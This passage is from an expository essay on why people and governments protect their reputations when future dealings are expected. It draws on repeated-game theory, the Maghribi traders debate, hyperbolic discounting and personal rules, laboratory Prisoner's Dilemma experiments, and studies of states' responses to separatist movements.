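Ann doesn't have a reputation in this example, because nobody knows that she started it. She fears that trust in general will collapse. The punishment also falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and a single mistake would set it off. Fudenberg and Wolitzky point out in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that the classic models leave out such noise. When they included it, they found that community enforcement was mainly useful for low-stakes relationships, such as those in which people exchange advice or job recommendations.

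Dealings between strangers also differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma in many ways. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, showed that anonymous communities can sustain cooperation in a much wider range of games if they begin with a phase in which one group's members build trust by forgoing short-run gains from cheating.

Kandori's other result is closer to ordinary reputation. He assumed that each person carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and that the community updates these labels by a fixed rule. Patient traders can then achieve any outcome that benefits them all. For example, a trader might permanently lose her licence for betraying another licensed trader, while anyone could betray an unlicensed trader without penalty. If Ann cheated in the first week, everyone she met afterwards would know. The threshold for her discount factor would again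 be 0.5, however large the town was, and innocent traders would not suffer.

The rule has to cover those who punish as well as those who cheat. If traders lost their licences for betraying an unlicensed person, nobody would want to carry out the punishment. The labels also have to be accurate, and somebody has to keep them up to date.

A community provides a trader with future partners only while she keeps trading. On her last voyage she can cheat without losing anything, even if everyone hears about it, unless she has something to sell when she gets home whose value depends on her reputation, such as a firm's name.

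### The Maghribi traders

The most discussed historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's store of old papers. A merchant who sent goods abroad often had to rely on an agent to sell them, and the agent could keep some of the money and blame the market. The economist Avner Greif argued, in work published from 1989, that the traders solved this problem without help from the state, because an agent who cheated one member of the group would lose the business of all of them. Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, summarises the elements of Greif's account as close social ties, repeated dealings and careful record-keeping.

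Suppose an agent can steal 100 dinars, and each later commission would bring him 20. A merchant who would have hired him twice more can threaten him with the loss of only 40, so he steals. If six merchants would each have hired him twice more, and all of them refuse to use a thief, he stands to lose 240 and stays honest.

Five of those merchants have lost nothing, so they need a reason to turn him away. One possible reason is that the others already have. An agent with little other work has little future income to protect, so he is more likely to steal from the next merchant who hires him.

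Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) disputed the evidence for this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. In the version they later published, they maintain that none of the examples offered shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. But they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally.

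Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the legal system had only a marginal role in problems between merchants and agents, and that his critics relied on legal actions unrelated to trade. In *The Maghribi traders*, a later reply, he added that they had cited one legal case 13 times in 16 footnotes and referred to it in nine different ways.

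It is hard to settle this dispute by counting cases. If agents feared that the whole group would shun them, few would have cheated, and the letters would contain few examples of shunning. The lack of clear examples is therefore weaker evidence against Greif than it first appears. But if agents feared the courts, they would also have cheated less, so a small number of lawsuits wouldn't show that the courts were unimportant.

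Both sides agree that merchants enforced some agreements informally, but they disagree about whether the whole group took part, which is what matters for Kandori's theory. A merchant who stops using a dishonest agent and warns a few friends is relying on repeated dealings within a small circle. The Maghribi traders are reasonable evidence that this happens, but much more doubtful evidence that a whole community will punish an offence against one of its members.

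### Precedents for oneself

Someone trying to drink less may have no audience except herself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks she can still have something like a reputation to protect, because she uses her present choice to predict her later ones.

His theory starts from the way people discount delayed rewards. The models so far have used a constant discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each period of delay. Ainslie holds that value instead follows a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Ainslie (2012), in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, describes these curves as a well-established fact. A simple version is

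value = amount/(1 + delay in days).

Suppose she can have a reward of 60 now or 100 tomorrow. The smaller reward is worth 60/1 = 60 and the larger is worth 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. If she had chosen ten days earlier, the values would have been 60/11 = 5.5 and 100/12 = 8.3, and she would have preferred the 100. She changes her mind half a day before the smaller reward is due.

A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* illustrates this with the writer John Cheever, who wanted to work in the evening. He made plans in the morning but thwarted them in the afternoon, when he preferred a drink. He needed a way to get through the hours when he had the wrong preference.

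Ainslie's solution is to bundle the choices. Suppose she faces the same choice every five days and believes she will choose each time as she does today. She is then choosing between two series of rewards. This table shows their total values today.

| Choices counted | Take 60 every time | Wait for 100 every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
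| 5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

With four choices, she still takes the 60, but with five she waits. The smaller reward is immediate only in today's choice. The other choices are far enough away that she prefers to wait in each of them, and four of these preferences together outweigh today's temptation.

Bundling makes no difference if the discount factor is constant. If each day of delay halved the value of a reward, the choice today would again be between 60 and 50. Every later choice would also favour the 60 in the same ratio, so adding more of them would never change her mind.

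Ainslie calls a policy of this kind a *personal rule*. Like the firm's suits, it depends on recurrence, and a known end can destroy it in the same way. Suppose she knows that the choice will come up exactly five times. On the second occasion she will take the 60, because only four choices will be left. She can foresee this, so she can't treat today's choice as a guide to the rest, and she takes the 60 today as well, even though waiting seems better from the table.

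A rule also depends on which occasions she counts as the same. Suppose she makes an exception for her birthday, and thinks that what she does on this birthday predicts only what she will do on later ones. She will wait only if those later birthdays add 10 points to the case for waiting. Eighty of them would add only about half a point, so she will take the 60. This needn't hurt her rule for ordinary days, as long as she doesn't start to find exceptions everywhere. A birthday is a much safer exception than "I have had a hard day" because it comes once a year and she can't move it.

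### When memory is poor

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, gave a different explanation of why lapses become precedents. In their model, a person is unsure how strong her will is and can't accurately recall her past motives and feelings. She remembers that she had a drink last Friday, but not how strong the urge was. She therefore has to judge her willpower from her actions, much as a rival judges the chain store. Bénabou and Tirole call this *self-reputation*.

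To illustrate with our own figures, suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she has a strong will. A strong-willed person resists on 90 per cent of difficult evenings and a weak-willed one on 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, if she resists tonight, she will later put the chance that she is strong-willed at 69 per cent. If she gives in, she will put it at 14 per cent. Next month she could try to give up drinking entirely, which would be unpleasant and would seem worthwhile only if she thought her chance of being strong-willed was at least 40 per cent. If she gives in tonight, she won't make that attempt, and the prospect of losing it gives her a reason to resist even if one drink would do her no harm.

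She would have no such reason if her memory were perfect, because she would already know exactly how hard the evening had been and how strong her will was, so she would learn nothing from her action. In the original chain-store game, a fight has no effect on rivals for the same reason.

Having little confidence at the start also weakens her reason to resist. If she puts the chance that she has a strong will at only 5 per cent, resisting tonight raises her estimate to about 11 per cent, and she still won't try to give up next month. *Willpower and personal rules* reports that self-control increases with self-confidence and decreases with earlier external constraints. The effect of constraints makes sense if people learn about themselves from what they do, since a month in a clinic with no alcohol is very little evidence of whether she can resist it at home.

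Self-reputation can also do harm. Suppose she has a good reason to break her rule tonight but expects to remember only that she broke it. She may then keep the rule even though breaking it would be better for her. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that overly rigid rules of this kind can lead to miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. The honest mechanic who does an unnecessary tune-up has a similar problem, but he is worried about what other people will remember.

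People can also cheat by manipulating their memories. If someone can persuade herself next week that tonight didn't count, she has less to lose by lapsing and so less reason to resist. Self-control therefore depends partly on whether she can keep an honest record of her lapses.

### Does giving in today cause anything?

Ainslie's bundles face a natural objection. The table compares taking the 60 every time with waiting every time, but she could also take the 60 today and wait on the other four occasions. This is worth 93.0, more than either series in the table. Her choice today doesn't cause her later choices, so why should she choose as if she were deciding for all five occasions at once?

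Ainslie answers that her choice today affects what she will expect of herself. If she gives in, then in five days she will remember this and expect to give in on later occasions too. Waiting will no longer seem part of a series worth 83.0. It will seem worth only 50, compared with 60 for giving in, so she will give in again. Her expectations give her later selves their reason to wait, so the plan to give in just once fails if it takes that reason away.

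This is a good reply, but it assumes that she will take the lapse seriously. If she regards every lapse as a fluke, as the clients in an earlier example regarded the firm's suits, giving in today won't change her expectations. She can then give in each time and still wrongly believe that she will wait the next time.

Giving in today may also affect later choices only some of the time. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of changing each later choice, and that she would otherwise wait. She then needs at least 15 later occasions, rather than four, to make waiting worthwhile today. The same adjustment applies to clients who may not have heard about a suit.

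Bénabou and Tirole's model is easier to defend against the objection, because tonight's drink leaves a memory that clearly affects what she believes later. But the model assumes she has forgotten how she felt. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, claims that the shape of the discount curve can explain self-control in someone who understands her own situation.

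Neither account gives her a reputational reason to resist if tonight's choice has no effect on what she later believes or does. Suppose a doctor could tell from one evening's behaviour whether she would be drinking heavily in ten years, and she would remember nothing about the evening. Giving in would be bad news about her future, but resisting wouldn't improve it. Some decision theorists think she should resist anyway because her choice is correlated with her later ones, but that reason wouldn't be reputational.

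## Do people in experiments respond to expected repetition?

Outside the laboratory, people who expect to meet again often differ from strangers in other ways too. They may like each other or have friends in common. An experimenter can pair strangers at random and change only the chance of another round. If people act on the principle, they should give up more in the current round for the sake of later rounds when later rounds are more likely.

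The first experiments left it unclear whether people respond to expected repetition. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan found that 19 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when the chance of another round was about 10 per cent, and 36 per cent when it was about 90 per cent. In their next experiment, players cooperated less when the chance was 90 per cent than when it was 50 per cent. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, pointed out that the subjects in both experiments had played against the experimenter, not each other, and were not paid in proportion to the points they earned.

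### A die or a fixed number of rounds

Dal Bó recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who earned about $19 each for a session of about an hour. Each played one of two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs in points.

| What happens | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Player betrays a partner who cooperates | 100 | 100 |
| Both cooperate | 65 | 75 |
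| Both betray | 35 | 45 |
| Player cooperates with a partner who betrays | 10 | 10 |

In half the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, so the games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Everyone knew the rule, and no two people met in more than one game.

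The fixed games control for length. Raising the chance of another round also makes a game longer on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games for reasons unrelated to the future. A four-round game and a die game with a three-quarters chance of continuing have the same expected length, but only the die game always has a possible next round.

Once the students had some practice, 9 per cent cooperated in the one-shot die games, about 27 per cent when the chance of another round was one half, and about 38 per cent when it was three quarters. The next table compares the two kinds of game with an expected length of four rounds.

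| Round | Cooperation, three-quarters chance of another round | Cooperation, exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

In the last of the four fixed rounds, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. They also cooperated less in the first round than people in the die games, which suggests they anticipated the end. People don't seem to have overestimated how long the die games would last, because in a separate check 93 per cent guessed the right average length or a shorter one.

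An open future, however, accounts for only part of the effect of repetition. In the fixed-length sessions, about 10 per cent of people cooperated in one-shot games, and 35 per cent cooperated in the first round of four-round games. Using the die instead of a fixed length raised first-round cooperation by only another 11 points. The open future mattered much more in the shorter games, where 13 per cent cooperated in the first of two fixed rounds, compared with 31 per cent when there was an even chance of another round. Backward induction cannot explain the 35 per cent, but players might have cooperated because they hoped to be taken for tit-for-tat players.

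The students also responded to the payoffs in roughly the way the theory predicts. Under the grim trigger formula, the lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation is about 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. When the chance of another round was 0.5, between these two values, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first version and 19 per cent in the second. This difference did not appear in the one-shot games.

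### When cooperation is possible but rare

A three-quarters chance of another round is above the threshold in both versions, yet both players betrayed each other in almost half of all rounds. Inexperience is not the main reason. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience when no equilibrium could support it, but even experienced players often failed to cooperate when one could. Their later survey, which pooled data from many experiments, confirmed that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it.

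The threshold assumes that each player is certain her partner follows the grim trigger, but strangers in a laboratory can't be certain of this. In the second version, with an even chance of another round, we calculate that a player should cooperate only if she is at least 87.5 per cent sure that her partner will follow the grim trigger rather than betray every time. When the chance of another round is three quarters, she needs to be only 35 per cent sure. So it is not surprising that most pairs failed to cooperate when the chance was even, although cooperation was possible in equilibrium.

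Recent experience also affects how much people trust a partner. In games with an even chance of continuing, 15 per cent of choices were cooperative when people had just played one-shot games, compared with 38 per cent when they had just played games with a three-quarters chance of continuing. The chance of continuing was the same in both cases, but people had learned to expect different things of each other.

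Cooperation is harder still when partners change. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which people cooperated 55 per cent of the time when pairs stayed together with a 90 per cent chance of another round, but only 6 per cent when they changed partners after every round. In theory, patient strangers can still cooperate, as Kandori showed. Camera and Casari, in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, found that anonymous groups can keep cooperation going, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing help considerably. Their subjects mostly punished selectively, whereas victims in Kandori's model of an anonymous community betray everyone they meet.

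### How experience affects a known end

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) combined data from earlier experiments with a new one and found that the payoffs and the number of rounds significantly affect how much people cooperate at first. Backward induction predicts no such effect, because it implies that everyone will betray from the start in a game with a known end. The researchers treat initial cooperation separately from the breakdown of cooperation later in a game.

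In ten-round games, people typically cooperate often at first and less as the end approaches. As they gain experience, they tend to stop cooperating earlier. *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an unusually long test, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. For several days, the first betrayal typically came earlier and earlier in the game, but players who kept cooperating prevented a complete collapse. In Dal Bó's two-round games, cooperation fell from 20 per cent in the first game to 7 per cent in the tenth. In his four-round games, it fell only from 32 to 21 per cent.

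The model by Kreps and colleagues allows for cooperation until near the end, but doesn't by itself explain why cooperation breaks down earlier with practice. Perhaps people start with too high an opinion of their partners and gradually correct it, or perhaps they need practice to reason backwards at all. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, note that Andreoni and Miller found some support for the model when they changed what players believed about their partners' altruism. In a similar experiment, Cooper and colleagues concluded that reputation explained relatively little of what individuals did.

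### A borrower's good name

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested reputation more directly with a game about loans. In each of eight periods, a lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or keeps the money. Most borrowers earn more by keeping it, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repayment the better choice. Everyone knew how likely a borrower was to have these payoffs. In theory, an ordinary borrower should behave like the weak chain store, repaying early on and defaulting more often as the end approaches.

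After many repetitions, people played roughly in this way. But ordinary borrowers kept repaying until later in the game, and repaid more often, than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders had brought into the laboratory a "homemade" belief that a borrower might prefer to repay. The extra repayments were rational if lenders thought there was an additional 17 per cent chance of this.

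A doubt of this size can have a large effect. In the earlier chain-store example with b = 0.5, raising the initial belief that the store is strong from 10 to 27 per cent shortens the end phase from three towns to one.

The 17 per cent comes from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain, which weakens the explanation. When other experimenters repeated the game with the original payoffs, they got similar results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, people's behaviour changed, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and a homemade belief of this kind could not account for the change. The model therefore describes fairly well how a reputation rises and collapses in this game, but it predicts poorly what happens when the incentives change.

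### Four entrants or eight

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, did the same for the chain store. One player, the defender, faced eight entrants in turn. A weak defender got 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 if she shared the market and 70 if she fought. Compared with sharing, she therefore lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 for each entrant she deterred.

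Weak defenders often fought every early entrant, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong defenders. Those sessions were close to the original paradox, and Selten had expected people to behave this way. Jung and colleagues nevertheless rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

Tingley and Walter used the same payoffs with students at Princeton. Some groups played with four entrants and others with eight, and each group played the whole series four times. Entrants knew that a defender had a one-third chance of being strong. In a follow-up experiment, different students played with only one entrant.

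When weak defenders faced only one entrant, they fought just 8 per cent of the time, which means few people enjoyed fighting for its own sake. They fought far more often when more entrants were to come, especially in the middle of the series. Fighting was also worthwhile, because entrants who had seen a defender give in were significantly more likely to enter. One student understood why the last period was different: "At the fourth period no one's going to see the results of your action."

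The number of later entrants had much less effect. A defender facing eight entrants has more to gain from an early fight than one facing four, but defenders facing eight were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first entrant. In theory, the first three of eight entrants should stay out because even a weak defender would fight them, but the great majority of first entrants came in, and most weak defenders let them. Weak defenders who had not yet given in kept fighting until the next-to-last entrant, which was longer than the payoffs justified.

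Tingley and Walter found that many weak defenders either nearly always fought or nearly always gave in. Some who gave in explained that 160 was more than 70, so they were considering only the current entrant. With practice, more defenders fought early, but after four series about half of those facing eight entrants still gave in to the first. The entrants' boldness is harder to explain. They may have expected some defenders to play badly, or resented a game in which staying out gave them 95 points and the defender 300.

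These students seem to have noticed whether there was a future much more readily than they judged its length. The thresholds in the theory depend on both. Someone who decides whether to sue by asking only whether they will have other clients will get the easy cases right, but may bring suits that lose money when clients are few.

Trockel proposed that the defender should decide before she learns whether anyone has entered. Tingley and Walter tried this in one-shot games, and it made almost no difference.

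### Generosity with no future

In experiments so far, people have mostly sacrificed less when they had less at stake in future interactions, but they still make some sacrifices in one-shot games. In a dictator game, one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous stranger they will never interact with again. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, note that dictators are often generous. People also tip waiters in foreign cities they will never revisit, and pay to punish strangers in anonymous one-shot experiments. *Why humans might help strangers* adds everyday examples, such as giving up a seat on a bus.

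Anonymity alone does not make a game one-shot. Healy points out that in several experimental labour markets, employers paid higher wages and workers made more effort than the single-period equilibrium predicts, even though nobody knew whom they were dealing with. But these markets ran for many periods, so a worker might have feared that shirking would lower everyone's wages, including his own. Players in the dictator game have no such motive.

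This generosity would refute the principle only if people gave for the sake of their reputation. The experiments cast doubt on either the assumption that players care only about money or the assumption that they believe the encounter is one-shot.

Some of the cooperation probably comes from inexperience. In Dal Bó's one-shot die games, 26 per cent of players cooperated in the first game and 5 per cent in the tenth, though each game was with a new partner. This decline isn't conclusive evidence, because people who like to cooperate with cooperative partners would also stop after several betrayals. Neither betrayal nor strategic confusion easily explains a gift in a dictator game, where the outcome depends only on the giver's choice.

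### Mistaking a friend for a stranger

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, started from the fact that nobody outside a laboratory knows for certain that an encounter is the last. People lose a little if they cooperate with someone they never meet again, but they may lose a long and beneficial relationship if they betray someone they will meet many times. Natural selection should therefore favour people who often make the smaller mistake in order to avoid the larger one.

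They tested this in a simulation that ran for 10,000 generations of 500 agents each. Pairs of agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 3. Half of the encounters were one-shot and half were repeated. Each agent saw an unreliable clue about which kind of encounter it was in, then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their tendencies with occasional mutations.

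In the main example, an agent that judged an encounter more likely to be one-shot had a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. The first generation almost always betrayed in that situation. Their descendants evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time if repeated encounters lasted five rounds on average, and 96 per cent if they lasted ten. Better clues cut the chance of being wrong to 7 per cent, but agents still evolved to cooperate 47 per cent of the time if repeated encounters lasted ten rounds.

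The inequality for the suing firm explains why. Suppose an agent's partner will play tit-for-tat. The agent loses 1 now by cooperating, but gains 2 in each later round if the encounter continues. The expected gain is more than the loss whether there is a 16 per cent chance of five rounds (0.16 × 4 × 2 = 1.28) or a 7 per cent chance of ten (0.07 × 9 × 2 = 1.26).

These agents therefore follow the principle. They "believe" that the encounter is one-shot only in the sense that this is more likely than not, and a small chance of a long future can be well worth a small sacrifice. Zimmermann and Efferson reach a similar conclusion in their critique of the theory. When they specify the agents' psychology precisely enough, selection produces behaviour that fits an unbiased rational standard, with no need for a special bias towards cooperation.

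Laboratory subjects, however, are told by the experimenter that there will be no second meeting. Delton and colleagues reply that other signs may compete with that assurance, such as signs that the other players belong to the subject's own community. But the simulation offers only limited support for this. In the version just described, agents had one fixed tendency for every encounter they judged to be one-shot, so they couldn't treat strong evidence differently from weak evidence. In a second version, the agents evolved how much evidence they required. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of the one-shot encounters and betrayed in the rest, where the evidence of a single meeting was strongest, and an experimenter's assurance is about as strong as such evidence can be.

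The result also depends on how unforgiving the partners are. If a partner would overlook one early betrayal, an agent could betray in the first round, start cooperating only if there was a second, and lose nothing by being suspicious. Zimmermann and Efferson object that the agents can reciprocate only through tit-for-tat and can't adjust as they learn how long a relationship will last. Zefferman argued in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation* that the simulations instead show the benefits of a psychology that follows social norms. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that such complexity is unnecessary, and described Zefferman's work as an independent replication of their result.

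Researchers also dispute whether competition between groups made people generous, since groups whose members help each other may outcompete other groups. *Super-additive cooperation* reports that neither repeated dealings nor group competition reliably supports one-shot cooperation on its own when people can choose how much to give, not just whether to give. The simulation by Delton and colleagues let agents choose only whether to give.

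### Emotions that others can see

The economist Robert Frank proposed a different explanation in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as guilt and anger work as commitments. A person who would feel guilty about cheating doesn't cheat even when she could get away with it. This costs her money each time, but she may still gain overall if other people can recognise her honesty and prefer to deal with her. Blushes and facial expressions can reveal emotions because they are hard to fake.

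A simple example shows how reliable the signs of honesty must be for honesty to pay. Suppose a stranger decides whether to deal with you once, and accepts if she judges you to be honest. If she declines, you each get 1. If she accepts and you are honest, you each get 3. If she accepts and you cheat, you get 5 and she gets 0. If she judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, an honest person expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and a cheat expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. At 60 per cent, the honest person expects 2.2 and the cheat 2.6. With these payoffs, honesty pays if strangers judge correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

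This explanation doesn't depend on repeated interaction, and it can also account for generosity in anonymous experiments. Nobody can see the dictator's face, so her guilt brings her no advantage there, but she can't stop herself from feeling it. Frank reported experiments in which people who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether their partners would betray them. That accuracy may still be too low, however, as the 60 per cent case shows.

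### What could separate the explanations

Perhaps people simply care about fairness or the welfare of strangers. This explanation fits the gifts in dictator games most directly. It doesn't explain where that concern came from, so it is compatible with the other two explanations, which are about why the concern might have evolved. For example, someone can give because she cares about strangers, even if she cares about them because her ancestors often met the same people again.

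The explanations differ on when generosity should vary. If generosity is left over from repeated dealings, signs of a future relationship should affect it even in people who know there won't be one. Krasnow and Delton cite evidence of this kind about punishment. People punish more readily if they think the offender will otherwise mistreat them, if punishment would give them a reputation for defending their interests, or if they intend to cooperate with the offender later. But in those cases the punisher may actually benefit later, so these findings are good evidence that people punish partly for their own benefit, but much weaker evidence about why they also punish when they have nothing to gain.

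Robot partners make for a cleaner test, because players who understand that they are facing a robot can't be cooperating out of concern for its earnings. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against robots, and report in *Facing the Grim Truth* that some players had a persistent bias towards cooperation. Differences in cognitive ability predicted how close people came to the best strategy, while other personal differences predicted the bias. The bias could come from a habit formed in ordinary dealings with people, or from a wish to think of oneself as cooperative.

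## Do governments resist challengers because they expect more of them?

A government with twenty restless provinces has more reason to worry about its reputation than a government with one. If governments act on this, the one with twenty should be more willing to fight the first province that tries to leave, because more provinces will see how it responds. Political scientists have tested this on real conflicts, where the stakes are much higher than in a laboratory but researchers can't hold other factors constant.

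### Commitments that depend on each other

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, starts with the difference between defending one's own country and defending another. Nobody doubted that American troops would fight for California, but some Frenchmen doubted they would fight for France. A government that promises to fight abroad could change its mind when the time comes, so it needs to give others a reason to believe the promise.

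Schelling thought governments resist challengers partly to keep their other promises believable. The United States could tell the Soviet Union that it had to react in one place because otherwise nobody would believe it would react in another. Its commitments were therefore interdependent, and a territory of little value in itself might be worth a war. President Truman used similar reasoning to justify intervening in Korea.

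In the inequality for the suing firm, this would mean q is high even when the later dispute concerns a different issue on another continent. Early deterrence theorists mostly assumed this without testing it.

### Counting possible separatists

Governments have ordinary reasons to refuse independence to a region, such as its resources, military importance and place in the national myth (Griffiths 2017, *Who Counts?*). But Griffiths adds that states often fight long and costly wars to keep land of low value. Walter, in *Reputation and Civil War*, uses reputation to explain some of these wars. She argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede.

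Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, tested this explanation on separatist movements active between 1956 and 2002. She used the number of ethnic groups in a country to measure how many challengers its government could expect, assuming that any group might one day demand self-rule. She measured the future stakes by adding up the economic, strategic and psychological value of the land occupied by the country's minorities, and their share of the population.

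She then scored each movement by the most its government ever conceded: 0 for nothing, 1 for reforms that did not affect territory, such as language rights, 2 for territorial autonomy and 3 for independence. Her statistical model treats these scores as steps on a hidden scale of willingness to concede and estimates how far each factor moves a government along it. It controls for other factors, including the value of the land currently in dispute, army size and level of democracy.

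Using complete data on 86 movements in 51 countries, Walter estimated that each additional ethnic group moved a government 0.10 down the scale. Governments also conceded less when the land that might later be disputed had more strategic value, and when the minorities made up a larger share of the population. The economic and psychological value of that land had no clear effect.

To illustrate a shift of 0.10, suppose a movement has a 41 per cent chance of getting some concession. By our calculation, ten more ethnic groups in the country would cut that chance to about 11 per cent. This would be a very large effect, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval includes reductions to about 40 per cent and to about 1 per cent.

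A reputation for refusing concessions is useful only if it deters other groups. In an article for the website War on the Rocks, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cite research finding that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges. Walter's theory predicts this, but it could also happen because governments that are already losing control both concede more and face more challenges.

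Walter's book also uses laboratory experiments on undergraduates. Her experiment with Tingley supports the idea that the prospect of future encounters matters, but not the idea she tested in her study of governments, that resistance increases with the number of challengers.

### Checking what governments conceded

*SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel 2018) lists 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012, more than twice as many as earlier lists. The earlier lists tended to miss peaceful movements, especially in rich democracies. About 55 per cent of the movements on the list Walter used had been violent at some point, compared with 30 per cent of those on the new list for the same years.

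Sambanis and colleagues also disagreed with Walter about what governments had done. She recorded no concession to the Nagas or the Tripuris in India, although both groups got their own states within the federation, in 1963 and 1972. She also recorded none to the Chechens, although Russia offered its ethnic republics, including Chechnya, extensive autonomy in 1992. For the 51 movements that both coded, Walter found no concession in 59 per cent of cases, while Sambanis and colleagues found none in 4 per cent.

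Part of this gap arises because Sambanis and colleagues define a concession more broadly. For example, they count Morocco's 1988 agreement to hold a referendum on independence for Western Sahara, even though the referendum never took place. They therefore also tried a stricter definition, which required a government to have largely carried out what it promised and counted only major transfers of power as autonomy. Under that definition, 16 per cent of movements got nothing, still far below Walter's figure.

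The next table shows how the estimated effect of one more ethnic group depends on the data used. A negative number means that governments with more groups concede less, as Walter's theory predicts. A larger standard error means a less precise estimate.

| Data | Effect of one more ethnic group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's 86 movements | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| The same movements, with some concessions recoded | −0.04 | 0.04 |
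| The same, strict definition | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| New sample of 101 movements | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| New sample, strict definition | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The recoded versions change the concession scores of only 35 movements, because the other 16 shared movements lacked data on some other factor. Those changes are enough to remove most of the effect. In the new sample, governments with more ethnic groups concede slightly more, if anything. Sambanis and colleagues got similar results when they looked at each movement year by year.

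Walter's result was also fragile in her own data. India has more ethnic groups than any other country in her sample and supplied almost a tenth of the movements. Without India, the estimated effect falls by half and could easily be due to chance. The effect also loses statistical significance if the calculation allows for the 86 movements not being independent, since those in the same country face the same government.

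The new data are good evidence against a general rule that governments with more minorities concede less. They are weaker evidence about independence, the demand that governments probably fear most. Of the 303 concessions that Sambanis and colleagues recorded in their detailed sample, 242 were about autonomy and only ten were about independence. A government might grant autonomy freely because it is confident that nobody will infer that it would also give up territory. Russia was willing to grant Chechnya autonomy in the 1990s but not independence.

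Sambanis and colleagues accept that reputation may matter under narrower conditions. They suggest, for example, that independence for Puerto Rico would not set a precedent for Texas, because Texas, unlike Puerto Rico, is a full state. Similarly, beating a weak movement is unlikely to frighten a strong one. The number of ethnic groups is therefore a poor measure of expected challengers if most of those groups have little in common with the present challenger. Bormann and Savun also defend Walter's argument by specifying when it should apply.

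Both datasets also include only groups that made demands, and a government with an effective reputation for resisting would have deterred most groups from making any. The groups that still made demands may be unusually determined, or have some reason to think the government will give way. If so, governments that care a lot about reputation could still appear to make many concessions.

Another kind of test concerns states that help rebels abroad. A state might support members of its own ethnic group in one neighbouring country so that other neighbours treat their minorities better. Silve reports that states with more such groups nearby are more likely to support a rebellion by one of them, and that the groups then have more political influence at home. The data contain more than 280,000 observations, each for one group, possible sponsor, target country and year. These findings fit the principle,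 but a state with more related groups nearby may simply care more about them.

### Do other states learn from a retreat?

If would-be challengers ignore a government's past actions, the government has no reputational reason to resist them, however many it expects. Several scholars of international relations think this is roughly the situation between states.

Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. When a rival backs down in a crisis, its opponent is pleased and thinks circumstances left the rival no choice. The opponent therefore has no reason to expect the rival to back down next time, when circumstances will be different.

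On this account, a state that retreats may look irresolute to its allies, who dislike the retreat and blame its character, but it does not look irresolute to its enemies. If it stands firm, its enemies may conclude that it is stubborn, but its allies will say that circumstances made it fight. A government that goes to war to reassure its allies will therefore probably be disappointed.

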